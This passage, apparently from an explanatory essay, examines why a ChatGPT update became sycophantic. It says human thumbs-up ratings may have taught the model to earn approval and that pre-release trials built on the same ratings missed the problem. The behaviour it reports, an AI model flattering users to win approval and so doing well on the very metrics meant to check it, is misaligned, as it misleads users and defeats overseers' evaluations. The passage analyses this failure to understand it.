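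The comparison with reward shaping is limited because ChatGPT has no environment reward that defines its task independently of people. The existing signals covered qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, which also depend partly on human judgment. OpenAI did not report measuring whether value estimates converged, published no weights, and called its explanation an early assessment. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem the ratings caused without a test that removes them and leaves everything else unchanged.

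The checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, the company gave more weight to a trial in which users seemed to like the new version. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to earn approval would tend to do well in them. The outer loops in the Cart-Pole experiments could detect bad feedback because they evaluated it using a reward that the feedback couldn't change.
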